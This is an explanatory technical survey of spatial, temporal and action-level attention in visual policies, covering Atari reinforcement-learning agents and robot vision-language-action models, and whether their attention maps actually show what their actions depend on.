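# Spatial, temporal and action-level attention in visual policies: what each is meant to select, and whether it does

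## What is a visual policy, and what does attention compute inside it?

A visual policy is a learned function that maps images to actions. A game-playing agent takes in the screen and outputs a joystick move, while a robot takes in camera images and outputs a small motion of its arm and gripper. Many such policies contain attention, a weighting step that lets one part of the network draw more heavily on some inputs than on others, such as one region of the image or one past frame. The weights are easy to extract and overlay on the image, so researchers often take them as a sign of what the policy is using. How reliable they are as a sign depends on how the policy produces an action and on what an attention weight represents.

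### How a policy learns

At each time step t, a policy π receives an observation o_t and returns an action a_t or a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, without examples of correct actions. The agent acts, receives a reward (in a video game, the change in score) and adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained an agent this way on 57 Atari games.

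Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the commands, and the policy learns to reproduce the commands from the images. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training lowers the sum of L(π(o_t), a_t) over all recorded steps, where L measures the difference between the policy's output π(o_t) and the demonstrator's command a_t. *RL Token* (2026) describes cloning from large datasets as the dominant way to train generalist robot policies, and reinforcement learning as a way to exceed the limit on performance set by the demonstrations.

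Neither objective includes a term for attending to the right part of the image. If the mug stood in the same spot in every demonstration, a policy that finds the mug in the image can reach the same training loss as one that has memorised the spot, and telling them apart requires changing the scene.

### From pixels and words to motor commands

Most robot policies relevant to this topic are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained on robot data to output actions. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023.

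A VLA converts its inputs into a sequence of vectors, called tokens. A vision encoder cuts each image into small squares and produces one vector per square, called a visual token or patch. The instruction becomes text tokens, and some models add the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Transformer layers then pass information between tokens by attention, and the network produces actions from the result. VLAs differ mostly in how they produce the actions, and two closely studied models, OpenVLA and π0.5, do it in nearly opposite ways.

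OpenVLA follows the language-model pattern. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision encoder, a small network that projects visual features into the language model's input space, and Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The encoder turns one image into 256 patches, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), and the output is an action of seven numbers that gives the change in the gripper's pose and whether it opens or closes. A language model can output only tokens from its vocabulary, so OpenVLA divides each number's range in the training data, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token. If sideways movements ran from −2.56 to +2.56 centimetres, for example, each bin would span 0.2 millimetres. These bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. OpenVLA then generates an action one token at a time,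 each conditioned on the tokens before it. It was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces many actions at once. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, feed it the images from several cameras, the instruction, and the robot's state in the form of text tokens. A vision-language model processes all this, and a smaller separate set of weights, the action expert, handles the actions. The fuller account of the expert comes from the predecessor model, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe. There each future action has its own action token, and 50 of them make up one action chunk, which is a second of motion at the model's top rate of 50 commands per second.

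The expert generates the chunk by flow matching. It starts with a chunk A of pure random noise. At each step the network predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to shift the noisy chunk so that it comes to resemble what a demonstrator would have done, and the sampler applies the update

A ← A + δv, with δ = 0.1.

After ten such steps, the noise has become a usable chunk. The network learns these velocities from demonstrated chunks blended with noise in known proportions, by predicting the velocity that leads from each blend back to the original chunk. It denoises all 50 actions together, and at every step their tokens attend to one another and to the image and instruction.

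The two models also differ in which tokens can attend to which. In OpenVLA, the image patches come before the instruction and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the patches' vectors don't depend on the instruction. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens attend to each other, so a patch's vector may already carry information about which object the instruction named when an action token attends to it. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares these two models because of such structural differences.

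Neither model is the newest of its kind. Physical Intelligence offers later models through a hosted service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), while the code for π0 and π0.5 is public. Experiments that block attention need access to a model's internals, which is probably why so much of the evidence concerns these older systems.

### The attention formula

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula that VLAs use:

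softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one vector per row. The query belongs to the token collecting information, and the keys and values belong to the tokens it can collect from. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights, with weight i equal to e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(sⱼ). The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

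If three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the patches' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be their weighted sum, about 14.2. In a real model, each value is a vector with hundreds of entries or more, and the same arithmetic applies to each entry.

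The patch with score 0 still gets 9% of the weight because softmax never returns an exact zero. Only differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. The weights must also sum to 1, so they are distributed among the patches even when a query matches nothing in the image. This is one of several reasons why a large weight can mislead.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, count 768 visual tokens and 200 language tokens in π0.5, plus the 50 actions in the chunk. If attention were spread evenly over all of them, each would get about 0.1%, so a patch with 2% of the weight has about 20 times the average. An attention map drawn over the image leaves out the attention given to words and other actions.

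A policy has many attention maps. Each layer runs several copies of the formula in parallel, called heads, and a flow-matching policy repeats the computation at every denoising step. To draw a single map, researchers have to choose among these or average them. Wang and colleagues plot π0.5's weights at the last denoising step, whereas *WAM-Cache* (2026), a method for speeding up a related family of robot policies, records weights at the first step and averages over heads, layers and action queries. Two maps of the same policy on the same frame can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

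### Where the weights fall and where the query comes from

The formula is silent on what the tokens stand for. Two design choices settle that, and with it the kind of attention.

One way attention mechanisms differ is in what their weights range over. Attention is spatial if the keys belong to places in an image, and temporal if they belong to past frames or memories of them. A single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so a policy may need information from earlier frames, and temporal attention is one way to get it. Many policies have no temporal attention. OpenVLA, for example, receives only the current image and no history (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so it has no past frames to attend to.

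The other choice is where the query comes from. In the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, it comes from the memory state of a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the game from one step to the next. The network produces four queries before it processes the new frame. The agent takes the dot product of each query with the key at every image location, without dividing by √d, and a softmax turns the results into weights over the screen. In a VLA, the query can come from a word or an action token. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to each patch. When the query comes from an action token, the weights show which patches went into that action.

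In practice, where a model attends depends a good deal on which tokens supply the queries, so a description of its attention is incomplete without specifying them. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to the same OpenVLA frames twice, once with queries from the image and text tokens and once with queries from the action tokens. The two sets of most-attended patches overlapped by only about 50% on average, and often by less than 30% in individual runs.

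Spatial, temporal and action-level attention can overlap. "Spatial" and "temporal" describe what the weights range over, while "action-level" describes where the query comes from. When an action token in π0.5 attends to image patches, the attention is both spatial and action-level. If the same model were given patches from the last five frames, the weights would also range over time, so the attention would be temporal too.

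"Action-level attention" is the least settled of the names. *WAM-Cache* uses "action attention" for action queries attending to visual tokens, but Wang and colleagues also study how the actions in one chunk attend to each other, which involves no image. In both cases, the query stands for an action. There are other uses too.

### Localisation and dependence

A claim that a policy "attends to the right thing" can mean two things, and the evidence for them is different.

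Localisation is whether the attention weights fall on task-relevant regions, usually the target object, the goal location and the gripper. Measuring it requires only observation. Shi and colleagues average the action queries' attention over the patches at each step of a run and compare the resulting heatmap with the robot and object regions from the simulator.

Dependence means that the action changes when the attended content changes. To test for it, an experimenter must intervene, for example by moving or deleting the object, or by cutting connections inside the network. In a separate part of their study, Shi and colleagues cut connections by stopping action tokens from attending to image tokens, or to text tokens, and count how many tasks the robot still completes.

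Localisation and dependence can each occur without the other. Zhang and colleagues report that in π0.5, when an object is moved, attention from the object's name follows it to the new position, but the arm still mostly goes to the old one. A policy may also rely on part of the image that its attention map barely marks, if the information reached the action through other tokens. A well-placed heatmap is evidence of localisation. It can suggest what the action depends on, but testing that takes an intervention.

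### Atari games and LIBERO

Much of the evidence comes from two families of test bed. The older is the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a learning agent play Atari 2600 games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in score. The games are useful for studying attention because the things that matter are few and easy to see: the player, the enemies, a ball, perhaps the score. Researchers can also add an object to the frame or erase one and watch what the agent does. However, a flat screen seen from a fixed viewpoint poses few of the problems that a robot's cameras do.

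For robot arms the usual choice is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, first built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task comes with an instruction, 50 human demonstrations and an automatic check for success. There are four suites:

| Suite | Tasks | What varies between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | where the target bowl stands; an identical second bowl is present |
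| LIBERO-Object | 10 | which object the robot must pick up and place |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | the goal, with the same objects in the same layout |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | a mixture; 10 of these are long tasks, known as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10 |

High scores on LIBERO are weak evidence that a policy uses its camera images. The test tasks are the training tasks, with object positions shifted so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the bottle of salad dressing that a policy was supposed to pick up, and the arm still went to the usual place and closed its gripper on air. Their benchmark systematically changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings.

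Policies that score above 90% on the original tasks mostly fail once objects move or the task changes. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a collapse to 0.0%, which slightly overstates their results. With moved objects in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 0% for OpenVLA and π0. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official protocol, with 200 episodes for each suite and type of change. At success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so small gaps between policies mean little.

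Two of the changes are especially useful for distinguishing a policy that finds the object in the current image from one that relies on what it memorised in training. The Position change, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, swaps the requested object with another and keeps the instruction the same. If the arm goes to the old place, the policy has not found the object in the image, but it could be following either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction. The Task change separates these two possibilities by keeping the scene and requesting a different object in it. A policy that follows the scene goes where the original task would have sent it. A policy that uses the instruction to recall a memorised location goes where the newly requested object stood in training. Only a policy that finds the object in the current image reaches it.

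## What is spatial attention meant to select, and how is it built into a policy?

Spatial attention is meant to select the few regions of an image that the next action depends on. A robot screwing a cap onto a bottle needs to locate the cap and the neck of the bottle. The table and the wall are irrelevant and can make the policy worse, because a policy trained on a few hundred attempts may tie its movements to coincidental details of the background. Early designs also aimed to save computation, since a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, needs more computation as the number of pixels grows.

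The designs differ in how much of the image they discard and in what form they pass the rest to the part of the policy that produces the action.

### Hard glimpses

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built an agent that receives only a glimpse of the image at each step. A glimpse is a few square patches centred on one location. The smallest patch is sharp, and each larger patch covers twice the width of the one before with the same number of pixels, so detail falls off away from the centre, as it does in the human eye. A recurrent network combines the glimpse with its memory of earlier ones, then outputs an action and the location of the next glimpse.

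Researchers call this hard attention, because the agent picks one location instead of spreading weights over all of them. It is awkward to train because the agent draws its next location at random. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the result, but it can't trace that change through a random draw. Mnih and colleagues instead used a reinforcement learning rule called REINFORCE, which makes the drawn locations more probable when the total reward is higher than expected and less probable when it is lower.

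The agent played Catch, a game in which a one-pixel ball falls down a 24-by-24-pixel screen and the agent moves a paddle to meet it. The agent could know the ball's exact position only when the ball was inside its sharp patch, which covered 6 by 6 pixels. It was rewarded only for catching the ball. The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time and had learned to track it near the bottom of the screen. However, the outermost of its three patches was 24 pixels wide, so much of the screen was blurred rather than hidden.

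Glimpses helped more when the images contained distractions. In a digit-recognition test on images of 60 by 60 pixels, the error rate was 2.3% for a convolutional network and about 1.9% with glimpses. With fragments of other digits scattered over the image, the rates were 7.8% and 5.2%, respectively.

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea to Atari games and compared it with a soft alternative. A convolutional network turns each frame into a 7 by 7 grid, with one vector per location. A small attention network scores the 49 vectors, taking the agent's memory into account. The hard version draws one location at random according to the scores, while the soft version averages all 49 vectors, weighted by their scores. The table gives the best average reward per game. DQN and DRQN have no attention. DQN is DeepMind's original Atari agent,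 which receives four frames at a time, and DRQN is a variant that receives one frame at a time and has a memory.

| Game | DQN | DRQN | Hard attention | Soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |

Soft attention beat hard attention in four of the five games. In Seaquest, the hard agent never learned to surface its submarine for air. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to REINFORCE's tendency to settle on mediocre strategies. They had already helped the hard agent by copying its vision layers from the trained soft agent and using the soft average in half of the training steps.

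Both did badly on Breakout. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the memory over too few steps at a time, but using more steps helped only modestly. The memory can't fully explain the poor results, since DRQN also has one and scored 72. The averaging is another likely cause, because a weighted average of 49 feature vectors contains no explicit coordinates, and a Breakout player needs to know where the ball is relative to the paddle.

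### Keypoints from a spatial softmax

For a robot arm, position is most of what the controller needs from the image. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) describes a policy that keeps nothing else. Its convolutional network produces 32 response maps, each showing how strongly one learned feature, perhaps the edge of a bottle, appears at each of 109 by 109 positions. A softmax over each map gives weights s, and the network uses them to compute the feature's average position:

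f_x = Σ s_ij x_ij  and  f_y = Σ s_ij y_ij

In terms of the attention formula, the values are the coordinates themselves. The result is 32 keypoints, or 64 numbers, which are all the visual information the motor layers receive.

Suppose a feature responds at two places, x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the keypoint lands at 0.23, close to the stronger response. If identical bottles stand at both places, the weights are 0.5 each and the keypoint lands at 0.5, in the empty space between them. The design assumes that each feature appears exactly once in every image.

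It works well within that limit. The average error in locating a toy cube was 1.30 cm. The error rose to 2.59 cm when an ordinary learned layer replaced the averaging step, and to 4.75 cm when the softmax was removed too. A PR2 robot using the full policy hung up a coat hanger, fitted a block into a shape-sorting cube, hooked a toy hammer under a nail and screwed on a bottle cap, with success rates between 89% and 100%. Clutter lowered the range to 62.5–100%. The policy did poorly when the clutter touched or covered the object, or when the background changed drastically.

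Which features become keypoints depends on the training objective. The vision layers first learned to predict the target object's position and then, with the rest of the policy, to produce the right motor commands. The second stage moved keypoints off the background and onto the target and the robot's arm. *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015) uses the same kind of keypoints but trains them to reconstruct the image, and they end up on the objects that moved while the robot was collecting data. Movement is a reasonable stand-in for relevance in a tidy laboratory, but it would also pick out a person walking past.

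### Queries that depend on memory

The filters behind these keypoints respond to the same features throughout a task, even though the relevant object may change during it. The Atari agent of Mott and colleagues instead computes new queries at every step, based on what has happened in the game so far.

Each frame passes through a set of vision layers, which have a memory of their own, and becomes a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Every location has 128 numbers: 8 form its key and 120 its value. The agent appends the same 64 extra numbers to both. These make up the spatial basis, which depends only on where the location is. One of them, for row i and column j of a grid with height h and width w, is

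cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w)

where u and v set how quickly the pattern varies down and across the screen. The others use different frequencies, or sines in place of cosines, so that together the 64 numbers identify a location.

The four queries, of 72 numbers each, come from the memory of a second recurrent network, the policy core. Comparing a query with the keys gives each location a weight A_ij, and the agent then computes an answer,

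a = Σ A_ij V_ij

which averages the values of all 540 locations. Mott and colleagues call this step the spatial sum. The policy core receives the four answers along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and the next action comes from its output. About 99,000 numbers describing the frame have shrunk to 736.

The spatial basis is needed because the sum ignores the order of locations. Without it, swapping any two locations, with their keys and values moving together, would leave the answer unchanged, and the policy core would get little information about where anything was. The basis lets the agent search by position as well as by content.

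A screen with only two locations, an enemy on the left and open water on the right, shows the difference. Each location has two numbers, one for content (1 for an enemy, 0 for water) and one for position (−1 for left, +1 for right). The left location is then (1, −1) and the right one (0, +1), and each pair serves as both the key and the value for its location.

A "what" query specifies content and leaves position at zero, for example (4, 0). The scores are 4 on the left and 0 on the right, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The answer is (0.98, −0.96), where the second number indicates that the enemy is on the left.

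A "where" query specifies position and sets content to zero, for example (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, and the answer is (0.02, 0.96). Here the first number is informative, because a value near zero means there is no enemy on the right. The names are easy to mix up, since a "what" query is used to find where something is.

If the enemy moves to the right, the "what" query's weight moves with it. The "where" query's weights stay the same, but its answer changes from (0.02, 0.96) to (0.98, 0.96). A query's answer can therefore signal that an enemy has arrived even if its attention map never moves. In the racing game Enduro, one of the agent's four heads worked largely this way, covering the stretch of road in front of the player's car.

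Queries can also mix the two. With the enemy back on the left, the query (4, 2), roughly "an enemy on the right", gives both locations a score of 2, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The answer is (0.5, 0), which describes neither location. Mott and colleagues argue that the risk of such blurring pushes the agent to learn maps that separate the information it needs.

Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407.1% on a scale where 100% is human performance. A feedforward baseline without attention had a median of 284.5%, and a recurrent one 45.0%. The medians exaggerate the agent's lead over the feedforward baseline, since each scores higher in 26 games and they tie in the other 5. The baselines also use a deeper vision network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. It does show that an agent can pass everything it sees through four weighted averages and still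 play about as well as the feedforward baseline.

A cleaner test changed only how the attention weights were computed. One variant used learned queries that stayed the same at every step. The other had no queries, and a location's weight depended on the size of its key. On seven games, the original agent had a median score of 541.1%, compared with 274.7% and 274.5% for the variants.

Mott and colleagues count this as a clear win in six of the seven games, but five is fairer because all three agents scored nearly the same on Enduro. That score is also the median of both variants. The gaps in the other five games are large. On Asteroids, for example, the original agent reached 541% and the variants 88% and 126%.

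The result was reversed on Seaquest, where constant queries reached 1,435.9% and memory-dependent ones only 28.2%. Mott and colleagues point out that enemies in Seaquest appear in a specific pattern, which leaves little need for sequential decisions. Erratic training may also have contributed, because the memory-dependent design scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the 57-game comparison.

### Ten patches out of 529

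*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) returned to hard selection but dropped the random draw. Its agent cuts a frame of 96 by 96 pixels into 529 overlapping patches, each with a query and a key. Comparing one patch's query with the keys of all the patches gives each of them a weight, and these weights sum to 1. A patch's importance is the sum of the weights it receives across all the queries, and the agent keeps only the ten most important patches.

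The controller receives only the coordinates of the ten patches' centres, 20 numbers in all, so a patch's content matters only in determining whether it makes the top ten. Gradient descent doesn't suit ranking patches and cutting off the list, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the parameters and moves towards those that score best. This is practical because the agent has only 3,667 parameters.

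The agent solved both of its test tasks, averaging 914 points in a car-racing game (900 counts as solved) and 1,125 in a Doom level about dodging fireballs (750 counts as solved). It also coped with cosmetic changes that were absent from training. With black bars down the sides of the racing screen, it still averaged 900 points, while an agent with 4.7 million parameters, trained to compress and predict whole frames, fell from 901 to 166, and a standard reinforcement learning agent fell from 865 to 615. A red blob on the grass distinguished the agents less clearly, since it hardly affected the standard agent either.

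Restricting a controller to the patches its attention selects doesn't ensure that the selection is sensible. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent's attention moved to the fake lane and the car drove over to it. They also replaced the grass with random noise and trained agents from scratch. All ten selected patches landed on the noise and none on the road, yet the agents still averaged 577 points, presumably because the noise showed where the road wasn't. Anyone checking whether the attention map covered task-relevant regions would call this a failure of localisation, but the steering depended entirely on the selected patches because the controller had no other view of the screen.

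*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) keeps the scheme but replaces the fixed squares with proto-objects, image regions that roughly correspond to objects in the scene. This gives the agent fewer regions to rank and more information about each.

### What a bottleneck guarantees

In the agents of Mott and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, everything the controller learns from the current frame has to pass through the attention step. In the spatial sum, if the value at one location changes by Δ while the weights stay fixed, the answer changes by exactly A_ij · Δ. A location with a weight near zero in all four heads therefore adds almost nothing to the answers. Because of the bottleneck, it also adds almost nothing to what the controller learns from the frame, which we couldn't conclude from the weights alone.

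Many small weights could still have a combined effect, so Mott and colleagues reran trained agents on four games after setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest. The agents scored between 88% and 116% of their original scores, with error margins of 11 to 29 points. There was no clear loss, so the agents were mostly using the locations with larger weights.

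That argument doesn't work for a VLA, because every patch remains in the sequence at every layer. An action token that gives a patch almost no weight in one head can still receive information from it through another head, in a later layer, or indirectly from other tokens. A low weight in one map rules out only one of these routes, so a researcher would have to rule out the rest to show that the patch had no influence.

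The same problem arose earlier in Atari agents with self-attention, where the queries come from the image itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019) inserted a self-attention module between two convolutional layers and added its output to the first layer's output, so the first layer's features still reached the second. Their main version beat the baseline in 5 of 10 games, two of them by less than 2%. To see what the agent relied on, they computed which parts of the network's last visual layer the chosen action's score was most sensitive to, rather than plotting the attention weights.

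A bottleneck's guarantee holds only for a fixed attention map. An object that appears in an ignored location also changes the key there, and the weights may then shift towards it. In Mott and colleagues' agent, the vision layers pass information between neighbouring locations at every step, so a value can reflect something that was elsewhere on the screen a moment earlier. The policy core also retains information from previous frames. Information can also pass through the bottleneck without the policy using it, so the bottleneck sets only an upper limit on what the current frame can contribute to the action.

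### What selection adds in recent robot policies

Two designs from 2026, by overlapping teams at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, apply strict selection to robot arms that learn by imitation. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FocusPool, which replaces the last step of a convolutional vision network, the one that condenses a grid of features into one vector. FocusPool makes a query from the gripper's position and whether it is open or closed, then averages the grid using attention weights set by that query. Because the gripper can be in the same position at different stages of a task, FocusPool uses the average to adjust the query and repeats the process, for three rounds in total. It passes only the final average to the policy.

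Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, go further and remove the unselected part of the image itself. Their module, Seeker, also refines a query over three rounds and learns by predicting the demonstrator's actions. They then freeze it. The frozen module keeps the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the attention weight and draws a box around them. A separate policy trains on the image inside the box.

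Both papers use MimicGen, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, and five of their tasks are the same. Both also include a baseline modelled on RVT-2, an earlier policy that zooms in on a predicted location. The baseline crops the image around the point where the gripper is next expected to stop, open or close. Success rates in percent:

| Task | Spatial softmax | RVT-2-style crop | FocusPool | Seeker |
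|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | 24.0 | 12.7 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| Square | 26.7 | 26.0 | 33.3 | 46.0 |
| Stack Three | 66.7 | 71.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Three-Piece Assembly | 17.3 | 26.7 | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| Pick and Place | 30.0 | 49.3 | 54.0 | 69.3 |
| Average | 32.9 | 37.2 | 51.3 | 58.7 |

Learned selection adds roughly 14 to 21 percentage points to the better of the two older methods. The gap between FocusPool and Seeker means less, because Seeker was trained on all its tasks together and uses larger images.

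On its own six tasks, FocusPool averages 52.7% and the best baseline 38.7%. The paper's headline gain of 36.2% is the relative difference between these figures. Removing the repeated rounds or the gripper information lowers the average by 6 to 8 points. Early in training, a weak extra loss also pulls FocusPool's attention towards the gripper's next stopping point. Without this loss, FocusPool still averages 46.2%, and adding the loss to a rival attention method made that method slightly worse.

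FocusPool does best on early layers, whose features are still fairly local, while the older pooling methods do best on late ones. But each location in the layer FocusPool normally uses can in theory draw on an area of 99 by 99 pixels, which is larger than the whole 76 by 76 image. A sharp FocusPool map is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about which pixels the policy uses.

In Seeker's ablations, most of the benefit came from removing the rest of the image, and very little from seeing the selected part more sharply. Seeker averages 62.6% success over its six tasks, close to the 64.2% of a policy whose crops are based on the simulator's ground-truth information about the relevant object. With crops taken from a low-resolution image, which add no detail, success was still 61.2%. It fell to 41.6% when Zhuang and colleagues gave the policy Seeker's attention-weighted average instead of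 the crop, and to 39.4% when they supplied the full image along with the coordinates of the box.

The gains carried over to real robot arms. FocusPool succeeded in 80.0% of attempts over three tasks, compared with 56.7% for the best baseline, and Seeker in 76.7%, compared with 48.3%. With changed lighting or backgrounds, Seeker's policy succeeded in 60.0% of attempts, compared with 20.0% for the best baseline. Selection may not explain all of that advantage, because Zhuang and colleagues also trained this policy on images in which they had altered the appearance of everything outside the selected region. Seeker also crops only the fixed camera's image, and the policy still receives the whole image from the wrist camera, so the crop is not a complete bottleneck.

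When Seeker was trained only to predict actions, its attention drifted towards relevant regions but stayed spread out, particularly in long tasks. Zhuang and colleagues made it more compact by adding a training stage that penalises attention weight outside a tighter box. They also had to overlay random textures on the training images, because attention otherwise went to irrelevant visual details early in training. They note that in phases of a task where the arm's own position is enough to predict the next movement, training does little to make the module find the object.

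## Does spatial attention land on what matters for the task?

Attention usually lands on relevant parts of the image, both in Atari agents and in the robot policies that researchers have measured. How much this means depends on how it compares with a map unrelated to the task, which can also cover the important objects fairly well because they are often bright, central and in the same place every time. Many papers don't make this comparison, and some show only a few selected images.

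### What the Atari maps show

Mott and colleagues overlaid the attention weights from their agent's four heads on the game screen. In most games, some of the highest weights fell on the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score. Attending to the score makes sense because the agent also learns to estimate its future reward during training, and the current score helps with that estimate.

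Two other patterns were less expected. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, where the screen is a map of a maze, a band of attention ran from the player along the corridors it might take next. When the band met a ghost, the agent scanned or took a different path. In games with balls or bullets, attention often rested on a spot the ball or bullet had not yet reached. Mott and colleagues call such a spot a trip wire. In Space Invaders, two trip wires followed the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crossed one, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, attention covered the general area of the ball until the ball passed a certain point, then narrowed to a spot on the ball's path. The agent moved the paddle when the ball reached that spot.

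Trip wires make localisation harder to score, because the empty space in front of a bullet is relevant at that moment, but a check against a list of objects would count attention there as a miss.

These descriptions come from watching videos, with no count of how often each pattern occurs. Mott and colleagues also ran one experiment to test whether the agent acts on what it attends to. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots at fish, they pasted a fish into the image at the start of an episode, coming from the left, which never happened in training. The fish existed only in the pixels the agent received, so the agent's shots couldn't destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. With the fish still there, it turned back and fired again.

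This is better evidence than a heatmap because it involves an intervention, and the agent's bottleneck meant the fish could affect the action only through attention. But the paper shows a single sequence and has no control, so we don't know whether the agent would also have fired at something harmless entering from the left.

Mott and colleagues also blurred one small area of a frame at a time and measured how much the agent's outputs changed. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the choice of move was most sensitive to the area around Pac-Man, which matched one head's map. The estimate of future reward was most sensitive to the corridors further ahead, which matched the path-scanning head's map. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the scanning "planning", as Mott and colleagues do, because the reward estimate guides training but doesn't choose the moves.

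### Maps that look random

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, examined the same agent's attention maps and were less impressed. In Space Invaders, one head's bright areas were above and to the left of the enemies, and another's were below and to the left. In Ice Hockey, Boxing, Chopper Command and Crazy Climber, Pham and Cangelosi could hardly connect the maps with what was on the screen, even though the agent had learned to play.

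They counted a game as learned if the agent reached 10% of human performance, which is a low bar. Mott and colleagues report that their agent reached 744% in Boxing and 644% in Crazy Climber, but 64% in Ice Hockey and only 12% in Chopper Command, where both baselines scored above 5,800%. A meaningless map is unsurprising when the agent plays badly. The maps for Boxing and Crazy Climber are more troubling, because the agent plays those games very well and a viewer can't tell from the maps why it does well.

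Pham and Cangelosi blame the convolutional layers, whose windows overlap, so one object can light up several grid locations. Going by the sizes in Mott and colleagues' appendix, each grid location corresponds to a square of about 8 by 8 pixels on the screen, but after two convolutional layers it draws on 20 by 20 pixels, and the recurrent layer widens that to at least 36 by 36. An object can therefore light up a square whose edge is 14 pixels away, on a screen 160 pixels wide.

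That could account for the shifted maps in Space Invaders, but not for maps that seem unrelated to anything on the screen. Some of those may be trip wires or other queries about a fixed place, which can look senseless in a still image. Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye, so they have shown that the maps are sometimes unreadable, but not whether the attention was misplaced.

They also had a rival design to promote, which uses non-overlapping windows and produces one map instead of four. They report clear, accurate maps in all 57 games, regardless of the agent's score. But if the maps are just as clear when the agent plays badly, we can learn little from their clarity about what makes the agent play well.

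### Comparison with human gaze

The gaze of skilled people is a less subjective standard. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a dataset of eye movements and actions from people playing 20 Atari games. The games ran almost frame by frame, which gave the players time to look around before acting. They scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier reinforcement learning papers.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added an attention module to a standard agent and compared the module's maps with this gaze data in six games. The maps predicted human gaze significantly better than random ones. This is an easy test, since a map that always marked the middle of the screen might pass it too. One of the paper's three measures, shuffled AUC, accounts for this by testing whether a map distinguishes where people looked in a given frame from where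 they looked in other frames.

The most informative study is *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Its agents have no attention mechanism. Guo and colleagues made saliency maps by blurring the image around one pixel at a time and measuring how far the network's last hidden vector moved, so the maps show which parts of the image that vector depends on, not attention weights. Agents also get into situations that human experts never do, and those frames have no recorded gaze, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on frames held back from training.

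Averaged over six games, the correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after, so more than half of the final agreement was present before the agents had learned anything about the task. A network with random weights responds to bright, distinct shapes, which are often what people look at in an Atari game.

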